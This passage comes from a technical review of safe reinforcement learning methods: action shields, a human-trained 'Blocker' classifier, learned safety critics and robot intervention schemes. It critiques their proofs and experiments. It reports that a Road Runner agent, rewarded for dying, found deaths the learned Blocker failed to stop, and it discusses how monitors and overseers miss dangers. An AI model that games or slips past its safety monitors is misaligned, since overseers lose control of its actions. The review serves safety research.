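The agent therefore experiences failure directly through unsafe actions that are not on the list. Those actions reach the environment, and when one of them ends the episode, the agent can learn to avoid similar ones. Learning can fill gaps in the list, but the agent has to fail in some of them first. Politowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their agent still has to interact with the environment to learn to avoid catastrophic actions. These failures do little harm in a simulator, but on a public road the shield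 would protect the car only from the accidents the user thought of.

### Three experiments

Politowicz and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In CartPole, a standard exercise, the agent balances a hinged pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, for up to 200 steps. In lane keeping, it steers a car in TORCS for about two laps. In the video game FlappyBird, it guides a bird through the gaps between pipes by deciding at each moment whether the bird should flap.

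| Task | Reward at each step | Listed bad actions | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1 while the pole is within 12° of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre; otherwise 0 | Once the pole leans more than 3° and is still falling, pushing the cart away from the side it is falling towards | The other push |
| Lane keeping | 0 on the road; −200 for leaving it | Steering right when the position is below −0.5; steering left when it is above 0.5 | The same amount of steering in the opposite direction |
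| FlappyBird | 1 for clearing a pipe; 0.1 for any other step without contact; −1 for hitting a pipe | Not flapping below the gap; flapping above it | The other action |

The CartPole entry follows the wording of the paper, which the printed formula appears to contradict.

The agents learned with standard algorithms. CartPole and FlappyBird used DDQN, a form of deep Q-learning, and lane keeping used DDPG, which can output continuous steering values. In FlappyBird, the agent learned only from screen images, but the shield used the bird's height and the edges of the gap as numbers, which the user or the game has to supply.

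With the shield, the CartPole agent converged on the best behaviour in 200 episodes, while plain DDQN had not converged after 500. The lane-keeping agent needed only 40 episodes, far fewer than plain DDPG. The gain in FlappyBird was much smaller. The shielded agent took 1,550 episodes to reach an average reward of 200, which Politowicz and colleagues treat as convergence, against 1,750 without the shield. That 11% reduction still cut computing time by more than 20 hours. All these results come from five training runs per method with different random seeds, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the FlappyBird one.

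These figures measure how fast the agents learned to earn reward. They are only indirect evidence about safety, because Politowicz and colleagues mainly measure total reward per episode. In lane keeping, that total is 0 if the car stays on the road and −200 if it leaves, whether it leaves after one second or near the end of the second lap. The researchers do not report how often each agent failed during training.

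Politowicz and colleagues' evidence on safety is a set of plots, each showing one test drive (or game) by the best policy an agent found. The shielded agents took no unsafe actions in these tests. But "unsafe" in the plots seems to mean "on the list of bad actions", so this result mostly confirms that the shield was working. Plain DDPG also drove safely in its test drive, after much more training. They stopped each learning curve at its highest point, reasoning that a user can save the best policy and ignore later training. This is reasonable for someone who wants a finished policy, but it leaves open whether the agents would have kept behaving well with further training.

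It is also hard to tell how much the agents learned beyond the list. The lane-keeping rule makes the car steer inwards whenever it is more than halfway to the edge, which is a large part of lane keeping. Plain DDPG had to discover even the correct direction by leaving the road. Testing an untrained agent behind the same shield would have shown how well the car drives with the rule alone. Without that comparison, the 40-episode result is good evidence that a little human knowledge can speed up training, but much weaker evidence that learning completes an incomplete safety rule.

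### Why the older shields did worse

Politowicz and colleagues compared their shield with two others. The first is the precomputed shield of Alshiekh and colleagues. The second uses a model to simulate what could follow an action, and rejects the action if every simulated future is unsafe.

In CartPole, the precomputed shield did better at first, but its agent learned more slowly and ended with a worse policy. Politowicz and colleagues give two reasons. Their safety rule covered only the pole's angle, while an episode also ends when the cart goes too far to one side. And when the shield replaced an action, the agent credited the reward to the action it had chosen. In FlappyBird, the precomputed shield prevented unsafe actions, but the agent never learned to play.

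Politowicz and colleagues describe the shield as a "crutch" in both FlappyBird and lane keeping, because the agent relied on it to stay in safe states and did not learn what to do in them. The way rewards are credited may explain this, since it gives an agent no reason to stop proposing blocked actions.

Their own agent records the action that the shield carried out, so the blocked action gets no false credit. But the agent also gets no evidence that the blocked action was bad, so it may keep proposing it.

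The model-based shield failed for different reasons. In CartPole, Politowicz and colleagues blame their incomplete safety specification, which led the shield to accept actions that ended in failure. In lane keeping, the shield's simulations kept finding safe futures even when the car was dangerously close to the edge. In FlappyBird, the agent with this shield learned faster than all the others, but it levelled off below both plain DDQN and the permissibility agent.

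Most of these failures depend on how the baselines were set up. Adding the cart's position to the temporal-logic rule would take one more line. Crediting rewards to the original action is a training choice, and Alshiekh and colleagues describe alternatives, including a preemptive shield. For lane keeping, the precomputed shield also could use only five steering values instead of a continuous range. The model-based shield accepts an action if even one simulated future is safe, but the agent need not follow that future. A more accurate model or a stricter test might have changed that shield's results.

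The comparison is still informative because users do write incomplete rules, and a method that tolerates them has a practical advantage. But the permissibility shield differed from the precomputed one both in its list and in how the agent recorded rewards. Finding out which made the difference would require an experiment that changed only one of these.

### What the correctness proof covers

Politowicz and colleagues claim that their shield has the same two properties as the tank's, correctness and minimal interference. Their proof of correctness is that the set A_unp(s) contains every unsafe action and the shield blocks everything in that set, so it blocks every unsafe action.

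This is valid for the set as they define it. The shield in their experiments, however, checks a list that the user wrote, which can be smaller. If L(s) is the user's list for state s, the proof requires

A_unsafe(s) ⊆ L(s) for every state s

and Politowicz and colleagues say explicitly that the user does not have to meet this requirement. They describe the lists for CartPole and lane keeping as non-comprehensive. They also suggest that the shield blocks unsafe cases the user left out, because the agent generalises to them. But a low learned value does not block an action. It only makes the agent less likely to choose it, and exploration can still select it.

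The lane-keeping list forbids steering right when the car is at −0.98, but not going straight ahead. If the car is pointing outwards, a steering value of 0 takes it off the road and the shield doesn't intervene. The backup policy can fail too, because it reverses the sign of the agent's steering value but keeps its size. A proposal of −0.01 becomes +0.01, which is too little to keep a car that is pointing outwards on the road. Politowicz and colleagues nevertheless argue that the reversed action must be safe because it steers the car away from the edge.

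The list also contains actions that do not belong in it. A car at −0.6 on a right-hand bend may have to steer slightly right to follow the road. As long as it can stay on the road afterwards, its return is 0, the highest possible in this task. The action is permissible by Mazumder and colleagues' definition, but the shield blocks it. This probably matters little for driving, but it affects the claim of minimal interference. Politowicz and colleagues present blocking merely suboptimal actions as an extra strength, but it would count as unnecessary interference under Alshiekh and colleagues' definition.

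Assumption 1 also fits the experiments poorly. It requires every unsafe action to end the episode immediately with the lowest reward. Pushing the cart the wrong way when the pole leans 4° counts as unsafe. But the pole is normally still well within 12° after one such push, so the agent receives its usual reward of 1 and the episode continues. Steering right at −0.6 likewise earns 0, the same reward as perfect driving. Politowicz and colleagues argue that wrong pushes in CartPole always lead to failure, but an agent can often recover from a single one. The actions that satisfy Assumption 1 come at the very end of the sequence, when little else can be done.

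A smaller problem is that the current version of CartPole gives a reward of 1 for every step, including the one that ends the episode, according to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* page. A failure therefore earns as much as a safe step. Politowicz and colleagues specify a reward of 0 for failure, so anyone applying their method to the standard version would have to change the reward first. Without that change, the agent would still have a reason to balance the pole, because failing early would mean losing all later rewards, but Assumption 1 as written would be false.

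### A task in which crashing pays

Unsafe actions can be optimal even when Assumption 1 holds. The following counterexample is an independent check of the argument and is not from Politowicz and colleagues.

Designers often give an agent a small negative reward at each step so that it finishes quickly. Suppose a car loses 1 point for every step it drives safely, has 50 steps to go, and loses 10 points if it crashes, which ends the episode. A crash leads to a final state and has a lower reward than every other transition, so Assumption 1 is satisfied. Yet the car loses 50 points by driving on, or about 39.5 with a discount factor of 0.99, and only 10 by crashing. The optimal policy is to crash at once, which makes the crash a permissible action.

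The argument wrongly infers a suboptimal *return* from the lowest *reward*, because many small losses can add up to more than one large one. If safe steps never earn a negative reward, the argument works wherever the agent has a safe way to continue, because the first safe step earns more than r_min and later ones cannot reduce the total. All three experiments meet this reward condition, with safe steps earning 1, 0 and at least 0.1.

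For tasks with negative rewards, a stronger condition would repair the argument. If m is the lowest reward for a safe step, and the agent can stay safe from its current state, it is enough that

r_min < m / (1 − γ)

because m / (1 − γ) is the total for an endless series of the worst safe steps. With m = −1 and γ = 0.99, a crash would have to cost more than 100 points. In the 50-step example, anything above 39.5 would do.

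The condition matters most for the part of the safety specification that the user leaves to learning. The shield blocks the crashes on the list whatever the reward is. But a badly chosen reward gives the agent an incentive to look for crashes that are not on the list, and better training would make it better at finding them.

### When the shield reacts too late

Politowicz and colleagues concede that their shield guarantees safety for only one step, and give the example of a driver who turns too late to overcome the car's momentum. The tank's shield avoids this problem by computing in advance which states make a later failure unavoidable. With their shield, the user has to allow for momentum when choosing the thresholds, and a threshold that works at one speed may fail at another.

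A rough calculation for lane keeping shows how this can happen. A car is travelling at 28 metres per second (about 100 km/h) on a straight road 12 metres wide. It reaches position −0.5, 3 metres from the right edge, while pointing 20° towards that edge. The shield has allowed this because steering right is not on the list of bad actions until the car passes −0.5.

Suppose the car then steers left as hard as its tyres allow, with a sideways acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared. Its path is part of a circle with a radius of 28² / 9.8 = 80 metres. Before it is parallel to the road, it moves a further

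80 × (1 − cos 20°) ≈ 4.8 metres

to the right. The car therefore leaves the road even though it does nothing on the list and steers perfectly from −0.5 onwards. At 20 metres per second, the same calculation gives about 2.5 metres, and the car stays on the road. A safe list would have to take speed and direction into account, and working out the right combinations is the kind of modelling that the method was meant to avoid.

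FlappyBird has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The list forbids flapping when the bird is above the gap, but it allows a flap just below the upper pipe, which may carry the bird into the pipe. Politowicz and colleagues say their results confirm that the method deals with momentum, but the results support only the claim that a trained agent can learn to avoid such situations, which the shield itself cannot anticipate.

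### A likely sign error in the CartPole rule

The CartPole rule is only two lines long and concerns one of the simplest tasks in the field, yet it appears to be wrong as printed. In words, Politowicz and colleagues define the unsafe action as moving the cart away from the direction in which the pole is tipping. That is sensible, because the way to balance a pole is to move its base underneath it. Their formula, with θ for the pole's angle and θ̇ for its angular velocity, forbids

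pushing left when θ < −3° and θ̇ < 0

pushing right when θ > 3° and θ̇ > 0

Whether this agrees with the description depends on which direction counts as positive. The check that follows is not from the paper either. Green, in *Equations of Motion for the Cart and Pole Control Task*, measures the angle as positive when the pole leans right, counts a push to the right as a positive force, and derives how the pole moves. For a uniform pole, the angular acceleration can be written as

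θ̈ = [ g sin θ − cos θ · (f + mlθ̇² sin θ) / M ] / [ l (4/3 − m cos² θ / M) ]

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, f is the force on the cart, m is the mass of the pole, l is half its length, and M is the combined mass of pole and cart. The force appears with a minus sign, so a push to the right turns the pole to the left. CartPole code by Google (2020) uses the same signs, with action 1 as a positive force, and Gymnasium lists action 1 as a push to the right. OCaml's *package fehu*, which reproduces Gymnasium's version of the task, also treats action 1 as a positive force.

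The formula in the paper therefore seems to forbid the push that would save the pole. Take a pole that leans 4° to the right and is falling further at 0.1 radians per second. With the simulator's usual settings (a cart of 1 kg, a pole of 0.1 kg and 1 metre long, and a force of 10 newtons), the two pushes have these effects:

| Push | Angular acceleration | Angular velocity after one step of 0.02 seconds |
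|---|---|---|
| Right | −13.5 rad/s² | −0.17 rad/s: the pole swings back |
| Left | +15.7 rad/s² | +0.41 rad/s: the pole falls faster |

A shield that followed the printed formula would block the push to the right and replace it with a push to the left. The pole would then lean further and fall faster, so the shield would do the same at the next step. In a step-by-step calculation, the pole passes 12° after seven steps, or 0.14 seconds, and the agent can do nothing to prevent it.

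The error is most likely a slip in writing down the formula. The description in words is correct, and a shield that pushed falling poles over would probably not have sped up training. The good results do not completely rule out that the experiments used the printed formula, because an agent might learn to keep the pole within 3° and so never trigger the shield. The lane-keeping rule agrees with TORCS's sign conventions, and the FlappyBird rule is correct if height increases upwards, as it does in the paper's plots.

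If it is a slip, it is small, but it matters for a method that relies on short handwritten rules. The proof of correctness would hold for the wrong rule too, since the shield would reliably block everything on its list. Running CartPole would quickly expose the mistake, but a wrong sign in a rule that applies only in rare emergencies could go unnoticed until the first one.

### Randomness, combined actions and automatic lists

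Politowicz and colleagues restrict their analysis to deterministic environments. On an icy road, the same steering movement might be safe nine times out of ten, and a list that marks actions only as "allowed" or "forbidden" can't represent that risk. The user would have to choose an acceptable risk and estimate the probabilities. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court and colleagues, 2025) gives a strict guarantee for random environments, both during and after training. However, its method requires a known model of the safety-relevant dynamics, which the list was supposed to make unnecessary.

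According to Politowicz and colleagues, environments that change over time, or that the agent can observe only in part, would also need considerable extra design. They expect fewer difficulties with several agents, each of which would have its own list, or with actions that have several components. For such actions, they propose that the user examine each component separately, but this could miss actions that are dangerous only in combination. For example, hard braking and hard steering may each be safe at a given speed, while doing both together makes the car skid.

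The method also relies on the user to write the entire list. Politowicz and colleagues leave automatic construction to future work and suggest training a classifier to recognise safe and unsafe states. Research on action elimination gives some idea of what this would involve. The Action-Elimination Deep Q-Network learns which actions to drop in text-based games with more than a thousand possible actions, but one of its NeurIPS reviewers noted that training it requires an external signal identifying the actions to eliminate. For unsafe actions, that signal would have to come from a person, a model or an accident.

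*Inapplicable Actions Learning for Knowledge Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains a classifier to identify actions that cannot be carried out in a given state, such as moving right through a closed door. The classifier was highly accurate in all the environments tested, and it correctly classified the same movement as possible once the door was open. It was less reliable for the "open" action in states the agent had rarely visited. To keep exploring, the agent ignored the classifier with a set probability. When this probability was as high as 0.75, the agent took longer to find the best policy.

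Both findings would be bigger problems for a safety list. An agent can walk into a closed door hundreds of times without harm, so ignoring the classifier only wastes time, whereas ignoring a list of unsafe actions lets accidents happen. And if a shield works well, the agent seldom gets into dangerous states, so a classifier trained on its experience would have the least data for the states where mistakes do the most harm.

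## A human who blocks actions and a classifier that takes over

Someone who cannot write down which actions are unsafe may still recognise an unsafe action on sight. The method of Saunders and colleagues relies on this ability. A person watches the agent and blocks any action that looks catastrophic, without supplying a rule, a list of bad actions or an environment model. A classifier called the Blocker learns to imitate these decisions and then takes over the blocking permanently.

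A catastrophe is whatever the overseer decides to block. The category is meant to cover only actions that would be unacceptable even at the start of training. For example, a car that is learning to drive can be allowed to go too slowly but not to hit a pedestrian.

### Four and a half hours of blocking

Saunders and colleagues tried this on three Atari video games, with two of the researchers as overseers. They slowed the games down so the overseer could look at every frame. At each step the overseer sees the state s and the action a that the agent proposes. If the action is acceptable, it goes through to the game. Otherwise the overseer sends a safe action a* instead, and the agent receives a penalty r* in place of its usual reward. The software stores every pair (s, a), labelled as blocked or allowed.

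After 4.5 hours, the researchers paused the game and trained the Blocker on these labels. It is a convolutional neural network, a type commonly used for images. It uses the screen image and the proposed action to compute a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the overseer would be to block that action. The Blocker stops every action that scores above a threshold.

The threshold has to favour false alarms, because a false alarm only hinders the agent, whereas a miss lets a catastrophe through. The researchers start with a very low threshold, which blocks far too much, and raise it until the agent can learn the game. The game then ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours with the Blocker blocking actions.

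The Blocker is in effect a post-posed shield whose safe set comes from a person's labels rather than from a model. Its backup policy was simple in all three games, as the table shows.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | What replaced a blocked action | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen | "Up" | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same move without firing | None |
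| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | The agent chose again; the action with the lowest score always stayed available | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

Without oversight, an agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, the unsupervised agent died 5,000 times per million frames. The Blocker reduced this to 100 per million, a large improvement but still very far from an agent that never makes a fatal mistake.

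The blocking did not stop agents from learning to play Pong and Space Invaders well. The Pong Blocker worked without retraining on agents with other network designs and on one that used a different learning algorithm. It even stopped an agent that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. But the count of zero catastrophes comes from a set of training runs. The water tank's shield came with a proof covering every run its abstraction allows, whereas the Blocker, a neural network trained on examples, has no comparable proof.

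### Inputs that the Blocker had not seen

Road Runner was harder partly because its catastrophes are more varied, and partly because the game rewards one of them. If the agent dies at the right moment, it repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the unfamiliar second level. Researchers already knew that agents discover this trick.

An early version of the Blocker kept the death rate low for most of the first 16 million frames. Then the rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The agent had found a new way of dying to gain points, in a part of the screen that looked different from the Blocker's training images, and the Blocker failed to block it.

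The agent found the classifier's mistakes through random exploration, not a deliberate attack, and training reinforced whatever got past the Blocker and earned points. A classifier is only dependable on inputs that resemble its training data, and the inputs it receives change as the agent learns. When the reward also favours the forbidden outcome, learning pushes the agent towards inputs that the classifier gets wrong, which an agent without that incentive might never encounter.

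The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data. The retrained Blocker cut deaths from 2,000 to 100 per million frames. Much of the early failure therefore seems to have come from the overseers' mistakes, not only from a shortage of examples. To deal with shifting inputs in general, Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the overseer back to label more data as the agent's behaviour changes.

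### Why a penalty could not replace the Blocker

A designer might hope to remove the Blocker once the agent has learned to avoid danger. The Pong experiment described earlier showed that a large penalty without blocking is not enough to keep the agent safe. Saunders and colleagues ran the same test in the other two games.

The Pong penalty was 46 points larger than the best return the agent could achieve, and the Road Runner penalty was 15,000 points larger. Space Invaders was a weaker test because its algorithm clipped every reward to +1 or −1. The penalised agents caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones, but the rate did not appear to be approaching zero in any of the games.

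Saunders and colleagues blamed the Pong result on what is known as catastrophic forgetting. "Catastrophic" refers to how much is lost, not to accidents. A network uses the same weights for every situation, so updates made for one situation can make a forbidden move likely again in another.

The researchers tested this explanation by counting the forbidden moves attempted by an agent that had mastered Pong with the Blocker still in place. The agent could also have attempted these moves by chance, because its policy picks moves at random according to learned probabilities. The researchers therefore switched off the randomness and the learning separately.

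| How the agent picks its move | Still learning? | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by learned probabilities | Yes | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable move | Yes | 0.079 |
| At random, by learned probabilities | No | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable move | No | 0 |

The rate of attempts was higher when only the randomness was removed. Stopping only the learning cut the rate by three quarters, and doing both brought it to zero. This is good evidence that continued learning caused most of the attempts. Saunders and colleagues also found that, after the agent had mastered the game, the probability its policy gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3.

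Those swings make freezing the network a less reliable remedy than the table suggests. A designer who stopped training at a bad moment would be left with an agent that had a 30% chance of making a forbidden move. An agent that has to keep learning after deployment can't be frozen. Even after mastering the game, the Pong agent attempted about ten forbidden moves per million frames, which is why the Blocker in this scheme stays in place permanently.

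### What the labels cost

The overseer's time is the main expense, and Saunders and colleagues estimate it with a short formula:

C = t_human × ρ × N_cat

C is the total time spent watching and t_human the time a person needs for one observation. N_cat is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the overseer must look at, on average, to find one of them. For Pong the values were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120:

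0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours

The overseers needed so little time because an untrained agent often tries the forbidden move, which here was moving the paddle to the bottom of the screen. After about 200,000 frames, when the agent had learned to avoid it, ρ rose to around 100,000. If the overseers had started with an agent at that stage, collecting the same 120 examples for the classifier would have taken 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days of watching around the clock, or more than 330 eight-hour working days.

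Each label therefore takes more human time to collect when the agent is better or the catastrophe is hard to reach. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player can fall off ledges in many different rooms, and the algorithms of 2017 might have needed 100 million frames to visit them all. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a human would have to oversee the agent for a year or more. At 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about two and a half years. They conclude that their implementation would not scale even to other Atari games.

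An agent's caution can leave gaps in the labels, as happened in Space Invaders. After the overseer blocked it from shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of that barrier, where it had learned it would not be penalised. It rarely went near the other two barriers, so the overseer had nothing to label there. The researchers estimated that waiting for it to move would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the agent in the middle or on the right. This worked because they could place the agent anywhere and already knew where the missing catastrophes were.

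Saunders and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the human time required. The Blocker could learn from fewer examples, or the agent could look for catastrophes on purpose early in training, while a person is there to block them. The overseer could also take breaks and return only when the agent approaches danger or unfamiliar territory. This last idea needs an algorithm that decides when to call the overseer and never misses a new kind of catastrophe. The Road Runner Blocker failed to meet much the same requirement.

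### Catastrophes avoidable at the last moment

The overseers didn't need to be good at the games, because all three catastrophes were what Saunders and colleagues call "locally avoidable", meaning the agent can still prevent them just before they happen. In Pong, for example, the paddle can move up one step before it enters the forbidden zone. Losing a point in Pong is not locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier, and by the time anyone can see that the point is lost, no single move can save it.

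An overseer who waits for visible danger would fail even with the simple water tank. Nothing looks wrong when the agent opens the valve at 94 litres, and the overseer would have to calculate the limit from the flow rates, as the shield's software did, to know that the level is just above it. People also need time to react. The researchers could slow down a video game, but a fast physical process can't be paused for an overseer, and slowing a task too much can make the agent's learning take impractically long.

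### Feedback on behaviour that never happened

An overseer can also judge dangerous behaviour without the agent even attempting it. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, a DeepMind post by Leike and Reddy (2019), describes a method called ReQueST. It needs a dynamics model, which predicts how the environment responds to actions, and a second model that generates plausible starting states. The software uses these two models to compose imaginary episodes, and the user gives each step a reward. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those rewards. The agent starts to act only after this training, and it chooses its actions by planning ahead with the dynamics model and the reward model.

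The software designs the imaginary episodes to be informative. Some maximise the disagreement among several reward models, so that the user's answer helps resolve it. Some maximise the predicted reward, which exposes cases where the prediction is too high, and some minimise it, which produces examples of dangerous behaviour. A fourth kind differs as much as possible from earlier episodes. This deals with the problem behind ρ in the labour formula, because the user no longer has to wait for a catastrophe.

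In a simple navigation task, agents trained in one corner of a square and started their test in the opposite corner, near a trap. Agents trained with earlier methods had never learned about the trap and mostly crashed into it. The ReQueST agent always avoided it once it had enough feedback, though it reached the goal in only about 60 to 80% of runs. The underlying paper, *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), reports final performance at least twice that of the baselines. But the "users" in these experiments were programs that gave consistent answers, and the environments were easy to model.

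Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced the simulated users with people. Their agent sees a three-dimensional arena from a first-person view and has to eat three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors, told to stay away from the edge, each spent eight hours exploring the arena. A network learned to predict future images from these 160 hours of recordings. One contractor then spent another ten hours watching short imaginary clips and drawing a curve for each to show how good or bad every moment was.

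The finished agent considers 128 random sequences of 100 actions, picks the one with the best predicted outcome, carries out the first 50 actions and plans again. Counting every fall in the real arena, training this agent involved 3 to 20 times fewer than training a standard one, depending on the arena's size. The standard agent fell more than 900 times even in the best case. But it learned to eat all three apples, while the ReQueST agent averaged two.

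All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes by the contractors. Rahtz and colleagues say they did not try hard to prevent these and think more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero. When they removed the recordings with falls and repeated the procedure, the agent was about as safe as before. Apparently it could learn to avoid falling from the clips near the edge alone. They point out that some dangers come without warning, as when a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor lets go.

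ReQueST used about 170 hours of human work, compared with 4.5 hours for the Blocker in Pong, but it covered both the task and the danger in a more complex environment. The researchers still added a hand-written bonus for eating an apple, because an agent that earns reward for being near apples would otherwise walk up to one and stay there. Like the Blocker, ReQueST depends on people recognising danger when they see it.

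### A critic that learns from failures

A safety critic learns from the agent's own accidents, in a setting where they do little harm. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) train the agent first on an easier task, where it may fail as often as necessary, and then on the task where failures matter. The user supplies the practice environment and a failure indicator I(s), which is 1 if the robot has fallen or dropped something and 0 otherwise. Detecting that a robot has fallen is much easier than listing the movements that will make it fall.

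The critic estimates how likely an action is to end in failure later on. It learns in the same way as Q-values, with failures in place of rewards:

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ_safe · E[ Q_safe(s′, a′) ]

Here γ_safe is a discount factor, and s′ and a′ are again the next state and action. During the second task, the agent may choose only actions whose estimated risk is at most a threshold ε. If there are none, it takes the least risky action available. Estimated risk passes backwards from each failure to the steps before it, so the critic can rule out an action whose consequences come much later, whereas the Blocker's labels contained no information about delayed consequences.

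The discount factor limits how early the warning can come. With γ_safe = 0.9, for example, a failure certain to happen in 30 steps counts as a risk of about 4%, so a 5% threshold would allow the action. The estimate rises as the failure gets closer, but by then the agent may have no safe action left.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested the critic in three simulations. On a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell in about 1% of the time while it learned. A four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second fell around 5% of the time when it had to learn to walk at 0.4. Without a critic, the robot fell about three times as often using the same algorithm. A robot hand turning a cube dropped it less often with the critic than with any other method, but the unconstrained agent was better at turning it. Lowering the threshold ε made the agent more cautious, so that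 it took the direct route between the lava pits at ε = 0.2 but went the long way round at ε = 0.05.

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the risk stays below ε throughout the second task, under four assumptions. The critic's estimates must be exactly right for every experienced state and action. Practice must have covered everything the agent will meet later. Every safe state must have an action that can lead to another safe state, and every possible transition into failure must have a probability above ε. The researchers state that they did not make these assumptions in their experiments. The assumption about practice is the hardest to believe for a new task, and it rules out the kind of unfamiliar input that made the Road Runner Blocker fail.

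### Symbolic rules, written or learned

Symbolic rules avoid the difficulty of inspecting a neural network's decisions. In *Don't do it*, Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022) describe their method as an extension of the human-intervention scheme that no longer needs constant human oversight. Each rule forbids an action when certain relations hold between objects. In a game where the agent crosses a busy road, for instance, one rule forbids moving up when a car is close and directly above. If the agent picks a forbidden action, the software substitutes a random allowed action, or any random action if none is allowed.

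The researchers wrote the rules by hand for a small road-crossing game of their own and for four Atari games, and read the objects' positions from each game's internal state. One version of the method checked only the agent's random exploratory moves, and the other checked every move. In all five games, agents with the rules died or collided less often and scored higher than the same agents without them. In Ms. Pac-Man, the best score rose from 2,780 to 3,820 when the rules applied to every move.

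Some deaths remained because the rules cover only one step ahead. Ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man can corner an agent that doesn't plan several steps ahead, and no rule about its immediate surroundings will prevent that. The hand-listed bad actions for the car had the same limit. Nikonova and colleagues suspect that eliminating all unsafe actions would take a model and planning.

They also ran a short test of learned rules in their own road-crossing game. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, learned to sort states into safe and unsafe while the agent explored. The agent earned almost the same rewards as it did with a hand-written rule. This is encouraging, but the test covers one toy game and compares rewards rather than collisions. The classifier also judges the state that follows an action, so the method needs a way to predict that state, which the hand-written rules did not. The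 learned weights are also harder to read than a rule such as "do not move up when a car is above you".

### Interventions on real robots

Much of the 2025 and 2026 work on human intervention concerns robot arms and mostly measures whether the robot completes its task. The operator's workload is still a problem. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on five tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. With HIL-SERL, an established method in which an operator corrects the robot during training, the human intervention rate averaged 54% and was 77% for towel folding.

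They replace the operator with a second learning agent that chooses what controls the arm. It can leave control with the policy in training, steer the arm back towards a demonstrated path, or run a program of ready-made movements. It earns the task reward minus a penalty for each use of assistance, which gives it an incentive to stop helping as the policy improves. It must also let the policy act alone from time to time, to find out how good the policy has become. The human intervention rate fell to 0.77%, and the average success rate was 89.67%, compared with 83.67% for HIL-SERL.

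This comes close to removing the human labour that made the Blocker impractical, but the Blocker imitated a person's judgement of what is unacceptable, whereas Lin and colleagues' agent learns which form of control gets the task done. Its reward covers safety only as far as the task reward happens to include it. A human remains as an external safety override. *HiL-ResRL* (2026) similarly relies on an operator to trigger an emergency reset when the robot gets into a dangerous state. The operator also judges success, because automated vision classifiers are unreliable for fine work when objects block the camera's view.

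Another way to save labour is to let the robot ask for help, as Saunders and colleagues had suggested. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) reports that such a robot almost matched a method with continuous human monitoring after 5,000 steps, and made fewer requests than two earlier methods of this kind. However, the "human" expert was a trained policy that could answer at any moment and never got tired. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of whether a real person, called in at short notice, would understand the situation in time.

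Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, describe a system that lets an operator take over before a robot makes a mistake instead of after it. The operator wears a headset that shows the robot's next 1.5 seconds of planned movement as a coloured path in the real workspace, with a new prediction every half second. While the operator is in control, the software keeps recording what the robot would have done and pairs each rejected plan with the movement the operator made from the same position. Training then teaches the policy to prefer the operator's movement.

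With five correction episodes for each condition, the average success rate on real tasks was 70.3% for one type of policy and 76.9% for another. HG-DAgger, an older method in which the operator takes over after watching the robot's actual movements, reached 44.0% and 57.8%. Policies trained on the early corrections also made about ten times fewer unnecessary recovery movements. This kind of preview gives an overseer an extra second or so to prevent a mistake, if the robot plans that far ahead and the person can judge the plan. It would help with a badly aimed grasp, but not with a mistake whose effects appear a minute later. *StepSafe* (2026) trains an automatic monitor with a similar aim for language-model agents that use software tools, and gives it no credit for prevention once the harm has occurred.

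Early interventions still do not show an agent what it should be doing. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies agents that have no task reward and learn only from a supervisor's emergency stops. It describes the supervisor by a function φ(s, a), the probability of a stop when the agent takes action a in state s. If the supervisor stops every departure from the best action, only the best policy avoids being stopped. If the supervisor stops only one action in one state, a great many policies avoid being stopped, and most of them may be useless.

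In a simulated moon landing, for example, the supervisor stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground. Saunders and colleagues' agents were less prone to this problem because they also received the game's score. But their scheme requires the overseer to block only true catastrophes, which gives the agent the least information about everything else.

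The remedy that Pronovost and colleagues propose is to start from a policy π₀ that already knows something about the task, and to maximise

E[ Σ γᵗ ( −φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω · KL(π(sₜ) ‖ π₀(sₜ)) ) ]

The first term counts the stops. The second, KL, measures how far the new policy's choices differ from those of π₀, and the weight ω sets how much this difference counts. The agent changes its behaviour where that avoids stops and otherwise keeps to what it knew. The craft learned to land with this objective, and the method also coped with stops that were delayed or sometimes wrong. A starting policy that had itself learned only from the stops landed successfully almost half the time, and further training hardly improved it. Pronovost and colleagues used programs as the supervisors in all these experiments because it is difficult to control precisely how a human intervenes.

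## Rules about objects for an agent that sees pixels

A human overseer can recognise a pedestrian on sight, but a written rule about pedestrians needs a labelling function to connect the word "pedestrian" to the image. The FlappyBird shield received the pipe positions as numbers, but a robot on a street isn't given the positions of pedestrians. Its designer can let the agent learn from experience how its observations relate to the rule, or build a detector that finds the objects named in the rule.

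### A rule in terms the agent cannot observe
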